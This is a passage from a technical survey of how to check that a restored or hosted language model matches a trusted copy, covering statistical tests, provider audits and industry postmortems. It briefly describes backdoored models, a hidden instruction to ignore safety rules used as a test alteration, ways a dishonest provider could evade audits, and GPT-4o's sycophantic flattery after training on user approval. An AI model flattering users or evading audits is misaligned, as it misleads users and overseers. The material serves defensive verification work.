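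Sheng and Lu examined six language model updates. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points, but after every update the model got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal answered "howler monkey". The researchers tried to predict such errors from the new model's confidence and from how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and the change in probabilities often helped with programming, but no method worked well for every task and update. A verifier therefore can't rely on the new model's confidence to find these errors, and needs to compare its answers with the old model's or with the correct ones.

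An update can also make a model worse at one subject while its total score rises. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of models 2,000 questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall but did worse in physics. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did worse in law.

Cacioli classed 21% of the questions as reliably changed for Llama and 28% for Qwen. The Llama figure is probably too high, because it includes every question whose number of right answers out of ten changed by two or more. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten attempts will differ by that much about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. This also weakens Cacioli's finding that asking each question only once misses 42% of the changed questions, because some of the questions counted as changed probably hadn't.

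Asking each question more than once is still useful when a model answers partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates error due to the choice of questions from error due to variation in the answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, averaging several answers to each problem reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about four points to one or two.

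### A test suite for a restored model

Software engineers keep a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that they run after every change to check that what worked before still works. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends a suite of important cases and past failures for language models in fields such as healthcare. The team runs it whenever the model, its instructions or its data change, and compares the results with earlier ones. Restoring a model from storage is another good reason to run it.

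A suite for a restored model could contain the following:

| Part | What to include | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outputs | Logits or answers saved with the model, along with all settings | A match within the stated tolerance |
| Important subgroups | Enough cases from each group of users, language or type of image | No significant fall in any group |
| Safety behaviour | Requests the model should refuse, and harmless ones that resemble them | The right response on every repeat |
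| Long inputs | Texts near the maximum length, with the needed fact in different places | The known answer |
| Tool use | Recorded tasks with the tools' original replies | The right tool, called with the right values |
| Rare conditions | Past failures, unusual characters, damaged images and seldom-used settings | The known answer or recorded behaviour |

Recorded outputs take the least work to prepare because nobody has to decide whether they are correct. When the record holds text rather than logits, *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) recommends testing for consistent behaviour instead of an exact match.

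Subgroups need enough tests of their own. If a group makes up 5% of a 1,000-question test, it has only 50 questions. If its accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the total score would drop by only one percentage point. But checking many groups separately produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a sound model has a 64% chance of failing at least one check. To account for this, Kübler and colleagues simulate how large the biggest fall in any group would be by chance, and raise an alarm only if the observed fall is larger.

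For safety rules, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires a model to pass each test on all *k* attempts. A model that behaves correctly 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of passing five attempts in a row. The method also forbids teams from dropping a failing test to get a new version approved, although they can retire an obsolete test after a review.

Tool use is harder to repeat because the outside world changes. If a model looked up a customer's order before issuing a refund, the order may no longer exist when the verifier runs the test. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a system that records every call to a model or tool. The system can then run new code at selected steps and supply the recorded replies for the others. A verifier could run the restored model this way, with the tools' recorded replies.

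### Testing for change over time

If a verifier runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even if the model never changes. A sequential test controls the total false-alarm rate however long the monitoring lasts.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed such a test from the idea of a bet. A scoring program rates each answer from the original model and the current one, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier results, then bets on how the two models' scores will differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each pair of scores multiplies it by

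(1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)) / exp(*ε*)

Here *b* and *b*′ are the scores of the original and current models, *φ* is the network's output, and *ε* is the amount of change the verifier will tolerate. If the models differ by no more than *ε*, the bettor can't expect to gain. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the verifier can stop and report a change as soon as that happens. If *φ* gives 0.3 for the original model's score and 0.1 for the current one's, and *ε* is zero, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2, and seventeen such results in a row would take it past 20.

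Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three language models in stages and tested the resulting models for toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When only the random seed had changed, fewer than 5% of the tests detected a change. The researchers say their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. It also detects only changes in the behaviour that the verifier scores, so a toxicity test could miss a decline in arithmetic ability.

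Kaplan's method adds a check on the measurement. Before comparing two models, the tester compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. The tester also measures models with known amounts of harmful training to learn how small a change the questions can detect. When the tester then finds "no change", they can state how large a change could have gone unnoticed. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change even though two of the seven clearly had.

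### Whether a larger benchmark is enough

A large enough benchmark largely solves these problems for common faults. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean tests are enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520. Many loading faults affect far more than 1% of answers; a single prompt, for example, would have exposed the Nemotron-H model that answered everything with "and and and".

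Sampling quickly becomes impractical as faults get rarer. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a tester would need three billion runs without a failure to show by sampling alone that a program fails no more than once in a billion runs. At one test per second, that would take 95 years.

Choosing better tests can provide more evidence than running more of them. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A verifier would need about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harmful answers is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence. Inputs that a particular fault would disrupt are therefore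 more useful for checking a restored model. For example, a verifier who suspects the settings for long inputs could test the model with a long document.

A larger benchmark also can't make up for testing under the wrong conditions. Kaplan trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then tested it on unrelated questions about its own interests and harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, it looked the same as a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a verifier who tests only the default setting could approve a model that behaves badly in use.

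## Comparing the loaded model's outputs with a trusted copy

A verifier with a trusted copy has to choose inputs that would reveal a difference and decide how large a difference to accept.

### Images chosen for their sensitivity

In 2018, He and colleagues worked on this problem for customers who upload an image classifier to a cloud provider and can then only send it images and read the answers. These customers still have the original model and can use it to find images whose answers would change if somebody altered the weights.

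Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the model's output for image *x* when its weights are *W*. If someone changes the weights by a small amount Δ*w*, the output changes by approximately

*f*(*W* + Δ*w*, *x*) − *f*(*W*, *x*) ≈ (∂*f*/∂*W*) Δ*w*

In a model with one weight that outputs *w* × *x*, the derivative is *x*. Raising *w* from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the output by 0.01 if *x* is 1, but by 1 if *x* is 100. The customer doesn't know Δ*w* but can calculate the derivatives. If Δ*w* is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to the sum of the squared derivatives:

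*S*(*x*) = Σᵢⱼ (∂*f*ᵢ/∂*w*ⱼ)²

He and colleagues call this sum the sensitivity. They start with an ordinary photograph and repeatedly adjust its pixels in the direction that raises *S*. They stop before the picture differs much from the original, so that the provider can't easily recognize it as a test. The customer records the original model's answers to a few such images and later sends the same images to the cloud.

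One image may not be enough, because many networks set a neuron's output to zero when its input is negative, and the weights that multiply this zero have no effect on the answer. He and colleagues therefore generated 100 images and selected the few that together activated the most neurons. In one example, ten images activated 80.5% of 4,096 neurons.

The altered models were a face-recognition model with a planted backdoor, a traffic-sign model retrained in two ways to misread stop signs, and an object classifier compressed from 32-bit to 8-bit weights. The table shows how often the altered model gave at least one image a different top label than the original did.

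| Alteration | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recognition | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign misread as any other sign | 87.7% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 100% |
| Stop sign misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | >99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Two ordinary photographs revealed the first stop-sign alteration only 10.6% of the time. When the service returned its three most likely labels instead of one, a single sensitive image revealed all four alterations in every trial. In another test, on a very small model, the researchers added random noise to 1% of the weights and detected more than 95% of the changes, although the noise was large for typical trained weights.

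These rates come from drawing sets of images 10,000 times, apparently against one altered model per attack. They measure how reliably sensitive images exposed these alterations, but not how often the method would catch a new kind of alteration. The researchers calculated derivatives only for the last layer, because every attack they knew of changed it. An attacker who knew the test images could look for a weight change Δ*w* that left the model's answers on them unchanged.

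Zecheng He and colleagues report no false positives because they assume a model always gives the same output for the same input. If the cloud uses different hardware from the customer, an image tuned to magnify small changes in the weights may also magnify harmless rounding differences. The customer must make new images after every deliberate update, since the method can't distinguish an update from an attack.

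*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) proposes checking every answer rather than the stored model. The owner expands a ten-class model's last layer to 100 outputs and retrains it so that each of 30 secret groups of ten outputs gives the classification. Someone who edits an answer without knowing the groups will probably make them disagree. A small extra network also predicts a short code from the input, and the output has to match that code, which helps to catch an old answer returned for a new image. On two classifiers, the area under the detection curve (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.95 to 0.97 for edited answers and 0.87 to 0.88 for old ones. The owner has to prepare the model this way before saving it, so the method doesn't help with an existing backup.

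Researchers have also adapted sensitive inputs to language models. *API-TAIL* cites one such method for detecting tampering, RESF, from 2025.

### Comparing logits within a tolerance

Comparing a language model's text word for word usually doesn't work, because most services pick tokens partly at random, and rounding can change the text even when they don't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers, although the program always picked the most likely token. Unless the verifier can make the outputs exactly repeatable, the comparison has to allow for some differences.

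A verifier with access to the logits can give both models the same text, such as a recorded answer, and compare the scores they assign at each position. The text must be fixed in advance, because if each model wrote its own, one early difference would change everything after it. Reading a finished text is also three to five times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens together.

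Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change a model's probabilities, so it is better to compare log-probabilities:

ln *p*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The tolerance should come from measurements of the same model. Karvonen and colleagues ran each of their models in several configurations that they considered correct, using different GPU types and either one GPU or four. The differences between these runs show how much variation is harmless. They then deliberately introduced faults, including 4-bit weights and a wrong temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens), and measured how well a limit that flagged only 1% of correct runs detected the faulty ones.

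A limit on the difference at each token would raise too many false alarms. If one harmless difference in 1,000 exceeds the limit, a check of 10,000 tokens will raise about ten. Averaging the differences over many tokens works better, but an average can hide a rare bug that produces a few very large differences. Karvonen and colleagues found that capping the largest values made quantization easier to detect, while leaving them nearly intact worked better for detecting rare bugs, so they recommend running several measures side by side.

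Each configuration the verifier accepts may widen the tolerance. For Qwen3-30B, switching from the vLLM serving program to Hugging Face's library changed the results about as much as storing the model's attention cache (intermediate results kept to avoid reprocessing the text) in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main baseline because a tolerance wide enough to include them would also have included the 8-bit cache. They also suggest a simpler procedure in which the user picks one deliberate change that would still be acceptable, measures its effect, and flags any larger difference.

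### Testing whether two sets of answers match

Many services return only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether a sample of answers from such a service could have come from the same distribution as a sample from the trusted copy. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), needs a measure of how similar two answers are. They count the positions at which both answers have the same token, or the same character if the service doesn't reveal its tokens. If *k* is this count, then

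MMD = average *k*(*a*, *a*′) + average *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*)

where *a* and *a*′ are different answers from the trusted copy and *b* and *b*′ are different answers from the service, all to the same prompt. Suppose two of the trusted copy's answers match at 20 positions on average, two of the service's at 22, and one from each at 18. The MMD is 20 + 22 − 36 = 6. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about the same and the MMD would be close to zero.

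To test whether an MMD of 6 could be due to chance, the verifier pools the two models' answers, then many times splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

This measure can miss differences between models because it considers each position separately. Suppose one model answers "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while another splits its answers equally between "red bus" and "blue car". Each word is equally common in its position for both models, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because measures that can detect every difference need far more samples. For example, a measure that counted only identical answers might find no matches in a small sample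 of long texts.

The method was tested on five language models, which wrote 50-token continuations of 25 Wikipedia article openings in five languages. The altered versions had lower precision or a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three-quarters of the time. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test used Wikipedia text.

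In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as correct and flagged a service only if its answers differed from both. They flagged 11: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than $1. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those produced by Meta's weights about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model.

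A flagged service isn't necessarily worse or dishonest, since a different decoding setting also changes the distribution. Passing doesn't prove that a service uses the original weights either. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet its services passed every test. The test may have missed the quantization, or the audited services may not have used it. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the paper states that the company learned of the results only on publication.)

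*AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to models that choose among software tools. The test compares how often each model picks each tool for a given request. If the trusted copy chooses a search tool 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, and the service chooses each half the time, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With a short list of tools, enough samples will reveal any difference in these frequencies, but the test can't detect differences in what the models write.

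### A rank test

Asking a service the same question ten times may alert a dishonest provider, who could then send the repeated questions to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by asking the service each question only once. The test generates 100 answers to the same question with the trusted copy and ranks the service's answer among them.

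The verifier scores each answer so that the answers can be put in order. At every position in an answer, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens by probability, with the most likely token ranked 1. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer containing only the most likely tokens scores ln 1 = 0, and answers with less likely tokens score higher. The verifier then calculates the fraction of the trusted copy's answers that score lower than the service's answer, counting a random share of any ties. If 61 of the trusted copy's 100 answers score lower, two are tied, and the random share is one half, the fraction is (61 + 1)/100 = 0.62.

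If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over many questions the fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the verifier asks five questions and gets 0.80, 0.62, 0.95, 0.71 and 0.88. The test sorts them and compares them with five evenly spaced values:

| Sorted fraction | Evenly spaced value | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.1 | 0.2704 |
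| 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.1681 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.0900 |
| 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.0324 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.0025 |

The Cramér–von Mises statistic is the sum of the squared differences plus 1/(12*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. Here it is 0.563 + 0.017 = 0.58. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 0.45 for five questions, so the service's answers are less likely under the trusted copy than they should be. Fractions of 0.12, 0.35, 0.48, 0.66 and 0.93 would give a statistic of only 0.02.

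Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD, giving each test 100 answers from the service. They varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that couldn't detect the altered model at all would score about 0.05.

| Altered model | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
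| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights. Both easily detected a hidden instruction telling the model to ignore its safety rules, and the rank test scored at least 0.86 on it.

The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. When Zhu and colleagues audited a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged it in every trial and the rank test flagged it in 19%. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

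Both tests exceeded their nominal false-alarm rate of 5% when only the GPU changed. With Llama on an A100 instead of an A6000, the rate was 9.4% for the rank test and 14.2% for the MMD test. The rank test requires little from the service's customer, but it needs 10,000 answers from the trusted copy, each up to 30 tokens long in these experiments. It can miss a model whose answers differ from the trusted copy's but have equally typical scores. Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider who knows the method.

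### One-word answers

Language models are bad at picking random numbers, and different models favour different ones. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times each for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner used these preferences as a fingerprint, asking 165 models for numbers, letters, words, colours, animals, cities and coin flips in four languages.

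The test compares the frequencies of the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of frequencies and *m* is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the loaded model and the trusted copy differ in how often they give each answer to a question. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. If the trusted copy answers 42 80% of the time and 37 otherwise, and the loaded model does the reverse, the JSD is 0.28. The verifier averages the JSD over the questions and accepts the loaded model if the average is below a threshold.

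With all 40 combinations of question and language, Bruckner could set the threshold so that the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of different ones. With 16 combinations, both error rates were 9.5%, and the check took 240 one-word answers, costing from a fraction of a cent to a few cents. The verifier needs only a trusted service to compare with, such as the developer's own. Because it doesn't require weights or probabilities, this test, unlike the rank test, can be used for closed models.

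These error rates measure how well the test separates different models, which is easier than detecting a small change in one model. They also come from comparing two halves of the same set of answers, and results were worse when the trusted answers came from another provider. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.227 between two providers of the same model, and 0.463 between different models.

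Bruckner marked 10 of 34 provider pairs as anomalous and wrote that they differ more than two distinct models typically do. That overstates the result, because 95% of pairs of distinct models are further apart than the cutoff for an anomaly. The test also excludes models that must reason before answering, because reasoning changes how they choose the word.

### Counting improbable answers

A provider might serve the right model for 90% of requests and a cheaper one for the rest. The cheaper model's answers barely affect an average over all requests, but some of them may look very improbable individually. *API-TAIL* describes a test that counts such answers.

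The trusted copy processes each answer and calculates the surprisal of every token, −ln *p*, which is 4.6 for a token with a probability of 1%. It also calculates the average surprisal at that position for tokens sampled from its own distribution. The sum of the differences, divided by its expected standard deviation, gives a score *z* for the whole answer. If an answer's total surprisal is 30 higher than expected and the standard deviation is 8, its *z* is 3.75. The test counts answers with a *z* above 3.

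An honest provider's settings can also make answers more or less surprising, but they usually affect all the answers together. Before counting, the test therefore uses the temperature that brings the sum of the *z* scores closest to zero. It then compares the count with a limit that covers every configuration the auditor considers legitimate. In one experiment, the limit was 7 out of 200 answers.

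Across 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. On long answers, the test almost never detected one provider's version of that release, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. Services that used 4-bit weights also passed nearly every time on short answers.

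With limits wide enough to accept the same legitimate configurations, the rank test and the MMD test never detected a 10% substitution. The MMD test used two answers per prompt in the main comparison, but a separate check with ten gave the same result. The earlier experiments defined a correct service more narrowly, which made alterations easier to detect, but a wide definition is necessary when the provider's settings are unknown. When the auditors removed repetition penalties from their list of legitimate settings, the test flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time.

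### Methods that need the operator's help

A cooperating operator can supply better evidence than text. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a record of a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The operator records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the trusted copy on the same text and checks whether its activations match the record within a tolerance.

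*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used this method while training a language model with help from strangers' computers. Verifiers could check answers up to 100 times faster than those computers generated them. They could also check only a random sample, since a participant who doesn't know which answers will be checked has a reason to be honest about all of them.

*TOPLOC* reports that its method detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false positive. Karvonen and colleagues object that it uses one tolerance for all models, which they say is too loose to catch small changes such as quantization. When they fitted the tolerance to each model, they detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens using the same kind of record. They also propose a smaller record, made by multiplying the activations by a random matrix that both sides know. This reduces thousands of numbers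 to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between activation vectors. With this record, they detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

A record of activations shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A dishonest operator could write any answer, run the correct model over it and submit valid activations. To check how the tokens were chosen, Karvonen and colleagues have the operator and the verifier use the same random seed. Many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. With the same seed, both sides add the same random numbers.

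Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 5.0 and 4.6, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.2 and 0.9. Adding these to the logits gives totals of 5.2 and 5.5, so the next token should be "dog". If the operator reports "dog", the difference score is 0. If the operator reports "cat", the score is 0.3, the difference between the two totals. Rounding can cause a small score when the totals are nearly equal, but it doesn't explain a large one.

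More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The test detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens, while detecting an 8-bit attention cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. It was harder to fool than a test of average surprisal, which an operator could defeat by adjusting the altered model's temperature until the average looked right. However, when the researchers simply averaged the scores for Qwen3-30B on mixed GPU types, the test couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

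The verifier needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact sampling method. A customer of an open model can do without the seed and sampling method by setting the temperature to zero, which removes random sampling, and checking whether the service always picks the trusted copy's top token. This can reveal an accidental fault such as a wrong tokenizer, but a dishonest provider could pass the check by serving the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

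Cryptographic proofs that a computer ran the right model give stronger guarantees but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it.

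### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what the verifier must be able to get from each model:

| Method | From the loaded model | From the trusted copy | Typical size of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive images | Labels | Weights | 1 to 10 images |
| Logit comparison | Logits | Logits | One reading of each text |
| MMD test | Text | Text | 250 answers from each |
| Rank test | Text | Text and token ranks | 100 answers and 10,000 local ones |
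| One-word answers | Text | Text | 240 answers from each |
| Improbable answers | Text | Logits | 200 answers |
| Activation record | Activations | Activations | A few tokens |
| Seed-matched tokens | Text and seed | Logits | 300 to 5,000 tokens |

Someone who restores their own model can usually read its logits and should compare those. The text-based tests were designed for outsiders without that access, and they discard most of the information in the logits. Using 8-bit weights changes nearly every logit, so a direct comparison with a tight tolerance should quickly reveal the change, which the rank test and the MMD test mostly missed.

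The trusted copy should also run on an inference stack that is known to work. If the verifier loads both copies with the same faulty library, both will have the same fault and their logits will agree. Such a comparison would have missed the Transformers bug that reset an image model's batch-normalization averages, but a comparison with logits recorded before the model was saved would have exposed it.

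### Flaws that both copies share

Matching outputs show only that the loaded model behaves like the trusted copy on the tested inputs, within the tolerance. The comparison can't detect a flaw that both models share. In He and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, only the altered model had the backdoor, so a few images were enough to reveal the change, even though none contained the trigger. If the original had already contained the backdoor, the same images would have shown no difference.

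## Reports of faults in deployed models

Researchers planted many of the faults described so far. Companies that serve models to the public have also published accounts of faults that their checks missed, including which tests passed and what exposed the problem.

### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Its September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traces a month of complaints about Claude to three separate faults in the systems that served the models.

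The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests when it began on August 5. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud the share stayed below 0.0004%, so an auditor testing Claude there would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

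The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault was in the step that picks a token from the model's probabilities. The model computed these in bfloat16, but Google's compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the TPU, could run some operations in 32-bit precision. Two tokens with nearly equal probabilities could therefore tie in one operation but not in another. When the operations gave different results for which token was most probable, the step sometimes excluded the most probable token.

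Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug. The bug affected an approximate method that the TPUs used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

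Anthropic had tested its deployments with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these precautions didn't reveal the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong token may not change the result a benchmark scores. Each fault also had different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

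Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If someone had sent 500 benchmark questions through the public service in mid-August, about four would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all four answers had changed from right to wrong, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a model that gets 80% right. Sending the questions directly to correctly configured servers would not have revealed the fault. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

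Comparing the model's logits with those of a trusted copy would not have exposed the third fault, because the error occurred after the model had computed them. The seed-matched test of Karvonen and colleagues also checks how the program chose each token, so it could have exposed the fault if the verifier had used a batch size that triggered it.

Users eventually provided the decisive evidence. They began complaining in early August, but for weeks Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an earlier notice about a software rollout that degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until August 28. The dates match those of the second fault, which continued to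 corrupt some of Sonnet 4's answers until September 2.

### Unchanged weights in a changed product

In April 2026 Anthropic published a second report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the quality problems came from three changes to the products built around the model, while the weights and servers were working correctly.

The first change was a deliberate one in March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits at the medium setting. Users complained that the product felt less intelligent, and the company restored the old default a month later. The tests had measured the effect correctly, but Anthropic had misjudged whether users would prefer better results or shorter waits.

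The second change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A tester would have seen the bug only after leaving a session idle for more than an hour and then continuing it for several turns. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

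The third change added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product puts before the user's messages. The model was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines of the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

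If this means three percentage points, about 690 questions would be enough to detect the drop with 80% probability, by the formula of Kübler and colleagues, if 10% of the answers changed. The original evaluations may therefore have had enough questions but lacked the kind of task that the word limit harmed. Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or questions. If it ran many evaluations, one could show such a drop by chance, although the same one would be less likely to do so for two models.

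Neither hashing the weights nor comparing answers from Anthropic's API with those from a trusted copy would have revealed any of these changes. A customer who depends on an agent needs to test the whole agent, including its prompts, settings and memory.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

In OpenAI's best-known case, the company changed the weights themselves and then returned to an earlier version. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

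OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. It ran sets of test questions, evaluated safety, had experts talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups of people. The test questions gave generally good results, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the experts' impressions and released the update.

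The A/B test measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had also added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the update had improved the model.

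Checks for faithfulness would not have caught the fault, because the servers were running the weights that OpenAI meant to release. Comparing the update's answers with the previous version's would have revealed many differences, as it does after any update, but someone would still have had to decide which were harmful.

OpenAI monitored early use of the update for two days, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. OpenAI doesn't describe any tests of the restored model. The earlier version had a record with real users, which was stronger evidence than the update's test scores. However, OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, so the restored version may have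 had a milder form of the same flaw.

The company has since added sycophancy to its release tests. It also committed to blocking releases when testers report concerns, even if A/B test results look good.

### Copies that drifted apart during training

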